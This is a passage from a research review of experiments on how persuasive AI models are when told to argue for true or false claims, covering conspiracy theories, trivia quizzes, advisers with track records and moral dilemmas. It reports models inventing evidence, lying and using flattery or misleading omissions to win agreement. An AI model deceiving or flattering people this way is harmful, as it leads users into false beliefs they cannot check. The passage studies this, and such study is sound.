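The most accurate conversations may also have been about the most plausible theories. If so, some of the rise in belief would be a reasonable response to real evidence. That is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because another automated check classified 91 percent of the participants' theories as false and 2 percent as true.

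The accuracy instruction removed most of the false statements but still let the model choose which true ones to mention. Instructing the model to include the strongest evidence against its own side would address the omissions directly, but none of the four studies tested this.

### Differences between newer models

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models with their normal safeguards. They again allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of them were willing to promote conspiracy theories:

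| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when promoting | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Both promotion and debunking had larger effects than in the studies with GPT-4o, although these models also wrote about twice as much. Which side did better depended on the model, so the truth again had no consistent advantage. Claude had the smallest share of false claims and the largest effect when promoting. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results don't suggest that a model persuades better when it makes a larger share of false claims.

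The fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued for the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was told to do so. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent and refused outright in most of the rest. As a result, belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points among people assigned to hear GPT-5.2 promote it. Only 3.6 percent of its claims in these conversations were false.

GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a model that helps the true side much more than the false one, even when a user asks for the opposite. As with the accuracy instruction, the advantage comes from what the model will say. The same listeners would have had little protection against the other three models.

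### Evidence in favor of the truth

Although the average effects were similar, debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In Study 1, 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Some people may treat strong evidence that a theory is false as conclusive, but suggestive evidence that it is true as only a reason to wonder.

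The scale could explain part of this difference. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room to fall that far than to rise that far.

Corrections also worked. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a new conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In Study 2, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become almost certain about chemical spraying ended with a belief rating of 10.

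This shows that people can give up a false belief they have just acquired from an AI. But the conditions were unusually good. The correction came within minutes, it addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and it followed a warning from the researchers that those claims were probably false. Outside an experiment, few people would have any of these advantages. Corrections may also work less well against paltering, because there may be no false claim to rebut.

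Debunking and promotion differed more in how they affected what people were willing to tell others. In Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in support by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini had no detectable effect.

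Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing false stories can damage their reputation. This would reduce the harm from persuasive falsehoods, since fewer people would pass them on. But such caution does not show that listeners could tell which arguments were better. Debunking made people less willing to spread a theory even when it had not reduced their belief in it, so caution seems to explain more of the difference than a better understanding of the evidence.

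Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, whichever side the model took. Some of this may be deference to the model. It may also be reasonable to believe a claim you cannot check if you think the source is reliable, although in these experiments that trust left people open to invented evidence. People who used AI often were harder to persuade in either direction.

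### Who took part and what the studies measured

All the participants in the promotion studies were unsure about their theory, which made the comparison between the two sides fair but limits what it shows. A committed skeptic might reject the same invented evidence because it conflicts with many other things they believe. A strong believer might need better evidence to give up a theory than someone who is unsure. The 2024 study shows that models can debunk theories for believers, but none of these studies tested whether models can persuade firm skeptics that a theory is true.

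The researchers also measured the effects of promotion only over a few minutes. They could not ethically leave people with false beliefs for two months to see whether those beliefs lasted, so it is unknown whether the effects of promotion are as durable as the 2024 results. If people stop believing the evidence for a conspiracy theory once they look it up or hear friends object to it, the truth could have an advantage over time that these experiments would miss. Mill's argument for open debate depends on this kind of delayed correction.

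Automated systems produced the accuracy figures by picking out the claims and searching the web to check them. As in the political trials, obscure true claims may have scored too low, and such claims are probably common in arguments for conspiracy theories. This could exaggerate the gap in accuracy between the two sides, but it would not affect the changes in belief, which participants reported themselves.

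Conspiracy theories are also an unusual kind of falsehood. People have spent decades collecting suggestive facts about the Kennedy assassination and 9/11, and a language model can draw on them. It may be less persuasive when defending a false claim that nobody has argued for before.

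## Arguing for true and false answers to factual questions

Quizzes can test whether people can be persuaded of falsehoods that nobody already defends, such as the claim that Charles Darwin sailed on a ship called the Terrier. A persuader who wants a quiz player to believe this has to invent a case, because there are no existing arguments to draw on.

Quizzes also allow the cleanest test of the truth advantage, because researchers know every right answer and can randomly assign a persuader to defend either that answer or a wrong one. The true side in a quiz can be the one that asserts something or the one that denies it, whereas in experiments on conspiracy theories it is nearly always the one that denies, so a difference between the sides could reflect how people respond to denials.

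### Paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues paid participants £5, plus another £10 for the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans, which gave both sides a reason to try hard. In the first experiment, 354 quiz takers chatted with another participant, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. Some questions were true-or-false trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. The rest were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks.

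The persuaders saw the correct answer or, for forecasting questions, the recent trend. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be human or AI and might or might not be helpful.

The question about Darwin's ship shows how the persuaders lied. One human said the ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog, and claimed to have read Darwin's letters to the captain. Claude said it was the Endeavour, and that people get this wrong because Darwin wrote about beagles.

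Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. The table shows how accurate the others were, with the difference from working alone in brackets.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for true answers, and lowered it more when arguing for false ones. Bonuses went to the most accurate quiz takers, so being misled also reduced a person's chance of earning one. Accuracy rose less than Claude's 88.6 percent compliance rate might suggest, partly because a forecast counted as accurate only if it came true, but as compliant if it followed the trend.

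Honest persuasion was much more effective than dishonest persuasion relative to the number of answers each could change. Claude corrected about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22 percent of those that would have been right. Honesty had no advantage in percentage points because only about 30 in every 100 answers would have been wrong, which left fewer to correct than to spoil.

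The second measure may mislead too, because many people who answered correctly on their own knew the answer. If everyone who didn't know it guessed at random, about as many people would have guessed right as wrong, roughly 30 percent each. If Claude's lies worked only on those who guessed right, they changed about half of those people's answers, while its honest arguments corrected 41 percent of those who guessed wrong. On these assumptions, people who knew the answer weren't misled, and people who were guessing were no easier to lead toward the truth than away from it.

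The choice of questions also affects the result. After Liu and colleagues removed 12 questions that more than 90 percent of people got right on their own, honest persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 15.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9.

The second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and real or imaginary conspiracies. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when arguing for wrong ones. The next table compares compliance on the two kinds of question that both experiments included.

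| Persuader | Compliance with right answers | Compliance with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Human | 89.8% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek was reliably better than the humans only at deception. Deception left more room for a difference, since nearly everyone accepted the right answer whoever argued for it. The second experiment had no human persuaders of its own, so the comparison relies on people the researchers recruited separately.

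### Confident language and repeated lies

Liu and colleagues analyzed the chats to find out why Claude did better than humans. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Claude also used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". When the researchers considered several language features together, only the use of maximizers reliably accounted for part of Claude's advantage, about 1.4 of its 7.9 points.

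This suggests that sounding certain persuades people, which would help true and false answers alike. But this accounts for only a small part of the advantage, and the analysis only counted words from a list. DeepSeek used maximizers, such as "absolutely", even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. Persuaders that use these words may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as giving more specific evidence.

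Claude began the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than the humans, but its advantage shrank by about 1 point per question while the humans' success stayed steady. Most of the decline came when Claude defended wrong answers, where compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question. When Claude defended right answers, compliance fell by less than 0.5 points per question, a drop that could be due to chance.

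Quiz takers did not see the correct answers until the end, so they had to judge Claude by what it told them. Some caught it lying about something they knew. After a quiz taker stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, compliance averaged 60.5 percent, down from 72.6 percent. Compliance did not drop in this way with human persuaders. People who know some of the answers can therefore learn to distrust a persuader, which may protect them on questions where they know less.

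### An adviser with a track record

The four experiments by Jones and colleagues tested this kind of learning directly. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to choose the day when the jar was half full. The correct answer is day 9, but many people choose day 5. The questions were hard, and participants in the first two experiments got only 49 percent right, about the same as guessing.

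Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, and the models' instructions allowed them to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser built a record of being always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The adviser succeeded if the participant switched to its answer.

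Some participants received feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often advisers succeeded in the fifth conversation. A dash means the experiment did not include that record.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
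| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | Bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | Bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The success rates differ between experiments partly because the final questions differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants were unsure of their answers, with average confidence just over 20 percent. In Experiment 3, the final question was the one participants had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always had to argue for a false answer.

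Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as well as one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in Experiment 3 could easily be chance. Listeners who could reliably recognize bad arguments should have become suspicious after four conversations full of them. Participants in Experiment 2 did rate the always-wrong adviser as mistaken somewhat more often than the always-right one, but they followed its advice just as readily.

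This seems to conflict with the findings of Liu and colleagues, whose participants also got no feedback but grew more resistant. The questions in that study were easier, so quiz takers had more chances to catch an obvious lie. The quiz takers also had money at stake, and the researchers had warned them that their partner might not be helpful. Participants in the other experiments had no financial reason to be accurate, though those in Experiment 1 were told to think critically because the adviser might be wrong.

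Feedback made people more careful, but the always-wrong adviser in Experiment 1 still persuaded 61 percent of unsure listeners. With only two options per question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because listeners can choose the other answer. Even those who realized that the adviser was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

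### Reasons compared with a bare hint

In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message giving "The LLM Assistant's" answer, without explanation or conversation, so their agreement measures deference. In the final round, these messages succeeded 17 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for conversations. The adviser was always wrong in that round, so conversation made people much more likely to accept an answer they had been about 95 percent sure was false.

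The four earlier conversations included both true and false answers. Among participants who received no feedback and began by disagreeing with the adviser, the results were:

| Format | Success with true answers | Success with false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% |

Conversation raised the success of true answers by 56 points and that of false answers by only 16. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that reasons matter. If the true answers had simply been more plausible, the hints should have worked better for them too. Jones and colleagues suggest that conversation may expose contradictions and weak arguments.

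The comparison is imperfect because each adviser in Experiment 3 argued only for true answers or only for false ones during these conversations. Listeners could have become suspicious of a lying adviser and been persuaded less often by its false answers. But suspicion is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since the always-wrong adviser was just as persuasive in the final round.

### Who resists a false answer

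Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage more precisely by combining 677 conversations in which the listener initially disagreed with the model and the model's past record did not determine whether it argued for the truth. The models succeeded 81 percent of the time when arguing for true answers and 71 percent when arguing for false ones.

The 10-point difference was concentrated among listeners who were confident in their original answer. According to the researchers' statistical model, the truth advantage was about 1 point for someone who was 50 percent confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90 percent confident.

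| Listener's original answer | Adviser's success at 50% confidence | Adviser's success at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, so the adviser argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |
| Right, so the adviser argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |

Confidence alone protected people only a little. People who were confident but wrong gave in almost as often as those who were unsure, while people who were confident and right resisted much more, probably because they knew something the adviser could not explain away. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the results of the paid quiz, where people who knew the answer may have accounted for most of the resistance to lies.

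This result is less encouraging for ordinary use of AI. People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and in those cases the truth had almost no advantage. People also have trouble telling when they know something, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

Participants who enjoyed thinking were harder to persuade, which fits the idea that careful listeners scrutinize arguments more. Participants who reported expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade than others. Neither result shows who was best at telling good arguments from bad, because people who resist persuasion may be rejecting true answers as well as false ones.

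Models were more persuasive when arguing for true answers partly because they sometimes conceded when assigned false ones. GPT-4.5 did this most on the sourdough question, where it had to argue that a starter that keeps doubling reaches half its final size five days before it reaches full size. Across all four experiments, models conceded in 8 percent of conversations about false answers and in one of 1,467 about true answers. Concessions were rarer in the 677 combined conversations, and removing them left success rates of 81 percent for true answers and 73 percent for false ones, a difference just short of statistical significance.

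Models may also argue better for answers they would give anyway. In these experiments, the true answer was usually the one the model would have given. If a developer trained a model to favor a falsehood, or if its training data contained a common mistake, the advantage of arguing for the true answer might shrink or reverse.

The models' success at persuading listeners was only weakly related to the quality of their arguments. An automated check found false claims or faulty reasoning in 94 percent of the conversations in which the models argued for false answers and in 7 percent of those in which they argued for true ones, but most listeners accepted the answer in both cases.

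### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human participants who received the same instructions. Across all conversations, listeners ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83 percent of the time and with humans 65 percent. In the final round, which gives the fairest test of the truth advantage, GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with true answers and 63 percent with false ones. Humans succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones.

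The truth had a larger measured advantage when humans argued (32 points) than when GPT-5 did (15 points). But the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison used only 263 conversations. If the difference is real, one explanation is that skilled persuaders can make a good case for anything, as the theory of debate predicts.

Another explanation is that people find it hard to defend what they don't believe. When human advisers argued against the answer they had first chosen, they succeeded 74 percent of the time with true answers and 26 percent with false ones. When they argued for their first choice, the figures were 56 and 43 percent. Advisers were worst at defending answers they had recognized as false. A model has less trouble with this. GPT-5 never conceded in Experiment 4, while human advisers conceded in 6 percent of their conversations.

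When the humans argued for true answers, they made at least one false claim in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Such errors could make even a reliable adviser seem unreliable, which may help explain why a good track record increased GPT-5's success from 55 to 90 percent but made little difference for the humans.

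### What one success is worth

These results can show how much an observer learns when a persuader succeeds. For the combined conversations with models, the likelihood ratio of a success is 81 / 71, or about 1.14. An observer who starts at even odds should move to odds of 1.14 to 1, a probability of 53 percent.

| Persuader | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
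|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, combined | 81% | 71% | 1.14 | 53% |
| Models, listeners 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1.01 | 50% |
| Models, listeners 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
| GPT-5, Experiment 4 | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Humans, Experiment 4 | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |

A model's success in changing someone's mind is therefore almost no evidence that its answer is true, at least on questions like these. A human's success seems to be better evidence, though the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

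Models failed to persuade 19 percent of the time when arguing for true answers and 29 percent of the time when arguing for false ones, a ratio of 0.66. If a model fails to persuade someone, an observer who started at even odds should lower their estimate that its answer is true to about 40 percent. A success is less informative because models usually succeed whichever side they take.

The compliance rates from the paid quiz give a higher ratio for Claude, 88.6 / 45.7, or 1.94, but they include quiz takers who would have chosen the answer Claude argued for anyway. An observer who knows only that a quiz taker agreed with Claude should be about 66 percent confident that the answer is right. Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70 percent of the time, so agreement after a conversation with Claude was, if anything, slightly worse evidence than an answer given without help.

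All these ratios assume that the persuader is as likely to defend a falsehood as the truth and has no opponent. A chatbot that normally tries to be accurate deserves more trust, because its choice of answer is evidence. An opponent could also expose false claims. Researchers have tested this in debates about texts that the judge cannot read.

### Flattery and misleading statements

To see what successful persuaders did differently, Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the strategies in all 3,563 conversations. When the persuader was a model, two strategies predicted success even after they accounted for the truth of the answer, the listener's confidence and the other strategies. These were flattery, such as praising the listener's reasoning, and misleading statements, such as leaving out an important fact.

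Flattery multiplied the odds of success by 1.83 and misleading statements by 1.58. For a conversation with a 70 percent chance of success, that would correspond to an increase to about 81 percent with flattery and 79 percent with misleading statements. Flattery does not improve an argument, and misleading statements make it worse.

But these are correlations, and a model may flatter a listener who has already begun to agree. The researchers partly addressed this by looking only at the model's first message and accounting for how the listener had opened the conversation. Flattery still predicted success, but misleading statements did not, and people labeling the conversations often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Persuaders also almost never misled people without making false claims, so this does not test paltering by itself. An experiment that randomly assigned models to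 flatter or not would show more clearly whether flattery persuades.

### Explanations that do not support the answer

Most of these experiments varied whether the conclusion was true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, also examined whether the reasons supported the conclusion. They asked 589 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely 20 news headlines were to be true. Participants then saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a short explanation. About half the verdicts were deceptive.

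Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than deceptive verdicts alone. The difference between deceptive and honest explanations may partly reflect what people already believed. If participants could already tell many true headlines from false ones, honest explanations would often have confirmed their beliefs, leaving less to change than when a deceptive explanation contradicted them. The comparison with deceptive verdicts alone does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that made-up reasons persuade.

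The researchers also classified explanations as logically valid, meaning that their claims would support the verdict if true, or invalid, meaning that they only appear to support it. For example, one invalid explanation said that a headline about the American news channel Newsmax planning to expand was true because the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Even if both claims are accurate, neither shows that Newsmax plans to expand.

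Danry and colleagues found that logically invalid explanations were less credible, which reduced the effect of deception. This suggests people can notice some bad reasoning. In the Dutch experiment on the oral exam, by contrast, hardly any students mentioned that the evidence was inadequate. People may find it easier to see that a reason is irrelevant than that relevant evidence is too weak, although the two studies also differed in many other ways.

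The meaning of the result depends on how the researchers measured validity. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes two procedures. The researchers broke each explanation into premises and conclusions and judged whether the conclusion followed. They also asked GPT-4 how likely the public would be to think that each premise supported the verdict. The first procedure measures argument quality, but the second estimates perceived quality, and a link between perceived quality and persuasion would be close to the circular result that O'Keefe criticized.

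The earlier version had 1,192 participants because it also included trivia. At least one of its examples was mislabeled. It labeled the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used those labels, it counted people who accepted the correct explanation as deceived. The main results do not depend on this item.

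Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people logic so that they can resist deceptive AI. This might help with explanations like the one about Newsmax. It would not help much against the story about Darwin and the Endeavour, because a persuader that can invent any premise it needs doesn't need faulty logic. Listeners would have to check the facts, since they can't tell from an argument's logic that its premise is false.

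### Explanations for honest mistakes

Most AI errors are not deliberate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether explanations help people spot such errors. Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether a person earned more than a certain amount. For each decision, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Depending on their group, participants got the prediction with no explanation, a neutral one, a somewhat persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

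Explanations did not meaningfully change people's accuracy, however persuasive they were. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. This may not have made them more accurate because, in an exploratory analysis, explanations seemed to increase agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to decide but no more likely to follow the AI than neutral ones did.

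These results could occur even if people judged the explanations well. A student who studies hard, has never failed a class and wants to go to university will probably pass, and an explanation that cites those facts is reasonable even if the student fails. When the evidence is this uncertain, explanations for right and wrong predictions may be about equally good, so readers have little basis for telling them apart. An explanation could help more if it also included the failure rate among similar students.

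## Moral advice with good reasons, bad reasons and none

Landes and colleagues ran three studies of moral advice on everyday dilemmas. The first two tested whether it matters who gives the advice, and the third compared good, absurd and missing reasons for the same advice.

### Who gives the advice

In the first study, 189 adults in the United Kingdom read six dilemmas that set self-interest against other people's interests, such as whether to skip a birthday party for a favorite band's concert. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice favoring either the selfish or the unselfish option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then marked what the person in the dilemma should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the unselfish one).

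People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read unselfish advice. Whether they thought a philosopher or an AI had written the advice made no detectable difference, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable. They rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the unselfish advice.

The second study tested whether an adviser's earlier performance matters. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma about selling either a laptop or a used car. They then tried "AdviceAI", which was presented as a new system but was actually GPT-4o. In half of the conditions, the researchers instructed it to be very useful. In the others, they instructed it to give advice that looked useful but was not. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive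 dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

After three exchanges with AdviceAI, everyone saw sensible advice that GPT-4o had written on the original dilemma for the first study, then answered again. The table shows how far their answers moved, as calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After unselfish advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
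| Useful | 6 points more unselfish | 18 points more selfish |
| Useless | 11 points more unselfish | 18 points more selfish |

AdviceAI was at least as persuasive after giving useless answers as after giving useful ones. Given the margin of error, a good record could have widened the gap between the two kinds of advice by about 5 points, but not much more. Participants noticed the difference in usefulness, rating the useless answers at −33 and the useful ones at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. This result therefore cannot be explained by people not realizing how bad the adviser was, which may be why they followed a bad adviser in the quiz experiments without feedback.

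People seem to have judged the latest advice and largely ignored what came before. After one sensible answer, the average rating of the useless adviser rose from −33 to about 1. The size of the shifts may not be typical, because the researchers picked the laptop and car dilemmas after seeing that advice on them worked in the first study.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

In the third study, all 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice with sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. For the laptop promised to the uncle, the sensible reasons were that the extra money could pay for things like upgrades or education and that the uncle would probably understand. The absurd reasons included alien abductions, fortune-telling squirrels and laptops with feelings.

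The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points toward the selfish option. The average across that group and the group given good reasons was 8.4 points, so good reasons must have moved people by about 10. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, and Landes and colleagues conclude that giving good reasons was no more persuasive than giving no reasons.

However, a rough calculation from the reported statistics gives that difference a margin of error of about 4 points. The sensible reasons may have added nothing, or as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of the bare recommendation. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from these reasons, though it does rule out a very large one.

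The absurd reasons had a clearer effect. People who read them moved 6.9 points toward the unselfish option and ended up about 14 points away from those who read no reasons. It is less certain whether the absurd advice backfired or merely failed. The researchers had not predicted a backfire, and no group answered twice without receiving advice. If people tend to become more generous when they reconsider a dilemma, some of the 6.9-point shift would have happened without the advice.

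Participants rated the version with sensible reasons as better supported than the version without reasons, and were more likely to say that it had made them rethink. The two versions were about equally persuasive despite this difference in perceived quality.

### Conviction and deference

Landes and colleagues distinguish two ways advice can change your mind. If a friend tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike and you give up the idea just because they said so, you are deferring. If your friend reminds you that you only need a bike for five flat, paved miles to work, you may see for yourself that a mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable. You would then be convinced, and it would not matter if your friend were usually wrong about bikes. You can also defer and be convinced at the same time.

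The distinction matters more for moral questions than for questions about bikes. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with relying only on a friend's or priest's word that eating meat is immoral. Someone who does this may be right, but they don't understand why and have learned little that would help them with the next moral question.

Landes and colleagues conclude that their participants deferred, but not blindly. People accepted a recommendation if it seemed good enough and rejected it if they saw an obvious warning sign. This account fits all three studies.

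Another possible explanation for the weak effect of good reasons is that participants supplied the reasons themselves. The version without reasons restated the dilemma, so it still reminded them that the uncle would pay $200 and an online buyer $300. That $100 difference is the main and obvious reason for breaking the promise. The sensible version mostly added ideas for spending the money. A participant who read the bare recommendation could have reconsidered the $100, decided that it mattered more than they had first assumed, and changed their mind for a reason the adviser never spelled out.

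The quiz experiments support this explanation. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were much more persuasive than bare hints. Participants often didn't know why an answer was right, so an adviser could tell them something new. But most people already know the main considerations on both sides of a familiar moral dilemma.

A stronger test would use a relevant fact that participants could not guess. The adviser might reveal that the uncle has already bought another laptop and is only going through with the deal to be kind. If people who learned this changed their judgments no more than people who read only the recommendation, deference would be the likelier explanation.

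Researchers could also tell some participants that a coin toss had chosen the recommendation. Nobody has a reason to defer to a coin, so anyone who still shifted toward the recommendation would have to be reconsidering the dilemma for themselves or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The second study raises a problem for the deference account, because people usually defer to advisers they trust, and these participants followed one they had just rated as very poor. Landes and colleagues can reply that people decide separately for each piece of advice whether to defer. But if an adviser's reliability doesn't affect that decision, deference is harder to distinguish from reconsidering a question after someone brings it up.

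### Advice on the footbridge

Another experiment found the same pattern with a much more serious choice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to kill a stranger by pushing him off a bridge into its path. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The researchers varied whether the advice recommended pushing, whether it included an argument, and whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or from "a moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought it right to push the stranger.

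| Supposed adviser | Recommendation | With an argument | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, while the argument made no detectable difference. But participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out and find a justification afterwards. The version published in 2026, *Justification optional*, states more cautiously that advice "might" offer such a way out.

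The result has the same weakness as the laptop study, because everyone who reads the dilemma already knows that pushing would kill one person and save five. The analysis also included only participants who later correctly recalled both their adviser and the advice. People who ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it, and if so, excluding them would exaggerate its influence.

The advice came from the same team's earlier study, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). Asked the same question in different words, ChatGPT sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. Both kinds of advice influenced the 767 participants, yet 80 percent said they had not been influenced, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various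 areas* (Ikeda, 2024) later found that ChatGPT's advice was about as influential as an expert's, although it did not affect every kind of decision.

### Models that argue from duty or from consequences

These experiments measured opinions only minutes after the advice. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a model could change people's moral judgments for longer. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from duties, such as the duty not to harm an innocent person, and the other from consequences, favoring whatever does the most good overall.

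In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, which the researchers assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas once more without a model.

A person who refuses to cause harm might do so out of duty or because the harm wouldn't achieve enough. To separate these motives, the researchers used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a greater benefit, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both count against it. If *r* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when duty and consequences agree, and *s* is the share they reject when the two conflict, their scores are

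consequences = *r* − *s*

duty = *s* / (1 − consequences)

Someone who rejects 90 percent of the harmful acts when consequences and duty agree and 60 percent when they conflict scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for consequences and 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.86 for duty. The published averages use a different scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.

| Model | Score | Before | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
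|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised the score it argued for by about 0.8 and did not reliably change the other score. After two weeks, 72 percent of the gain in duty scores and 81 percent of the gain in consequence scores remained. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had adopted the arguments as their own. But the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their previous answers. Adding new dilemmas at the end would have shown whether participants had learned a way of thinking they could apply to other cases or only answers to those 20.

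The second experiment had 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model. The two models moved people in opposite directions. Consequence scores averaged −0.59 after discussions with the duty model and 0.62 after discussions with the consequences model, compared with 0.01 in the control group.

Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. People with higher duty scores were less willing to vote for each of them. Good arguments about duty should count against torture much more clearly than against abortion rights or gun restrictions, so this result is strange if people had absorbed such arguments. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a focus on duty makes people wary of endorsing any change, because they feel more responsible for harm they approve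 than for harm they do nothing to stop. The link between duty scores and willingness to vote for the policies is also partly a correlation, since the researchers randomly assigned the models but not the duty scores.

### Five-minute chats about immoral acts

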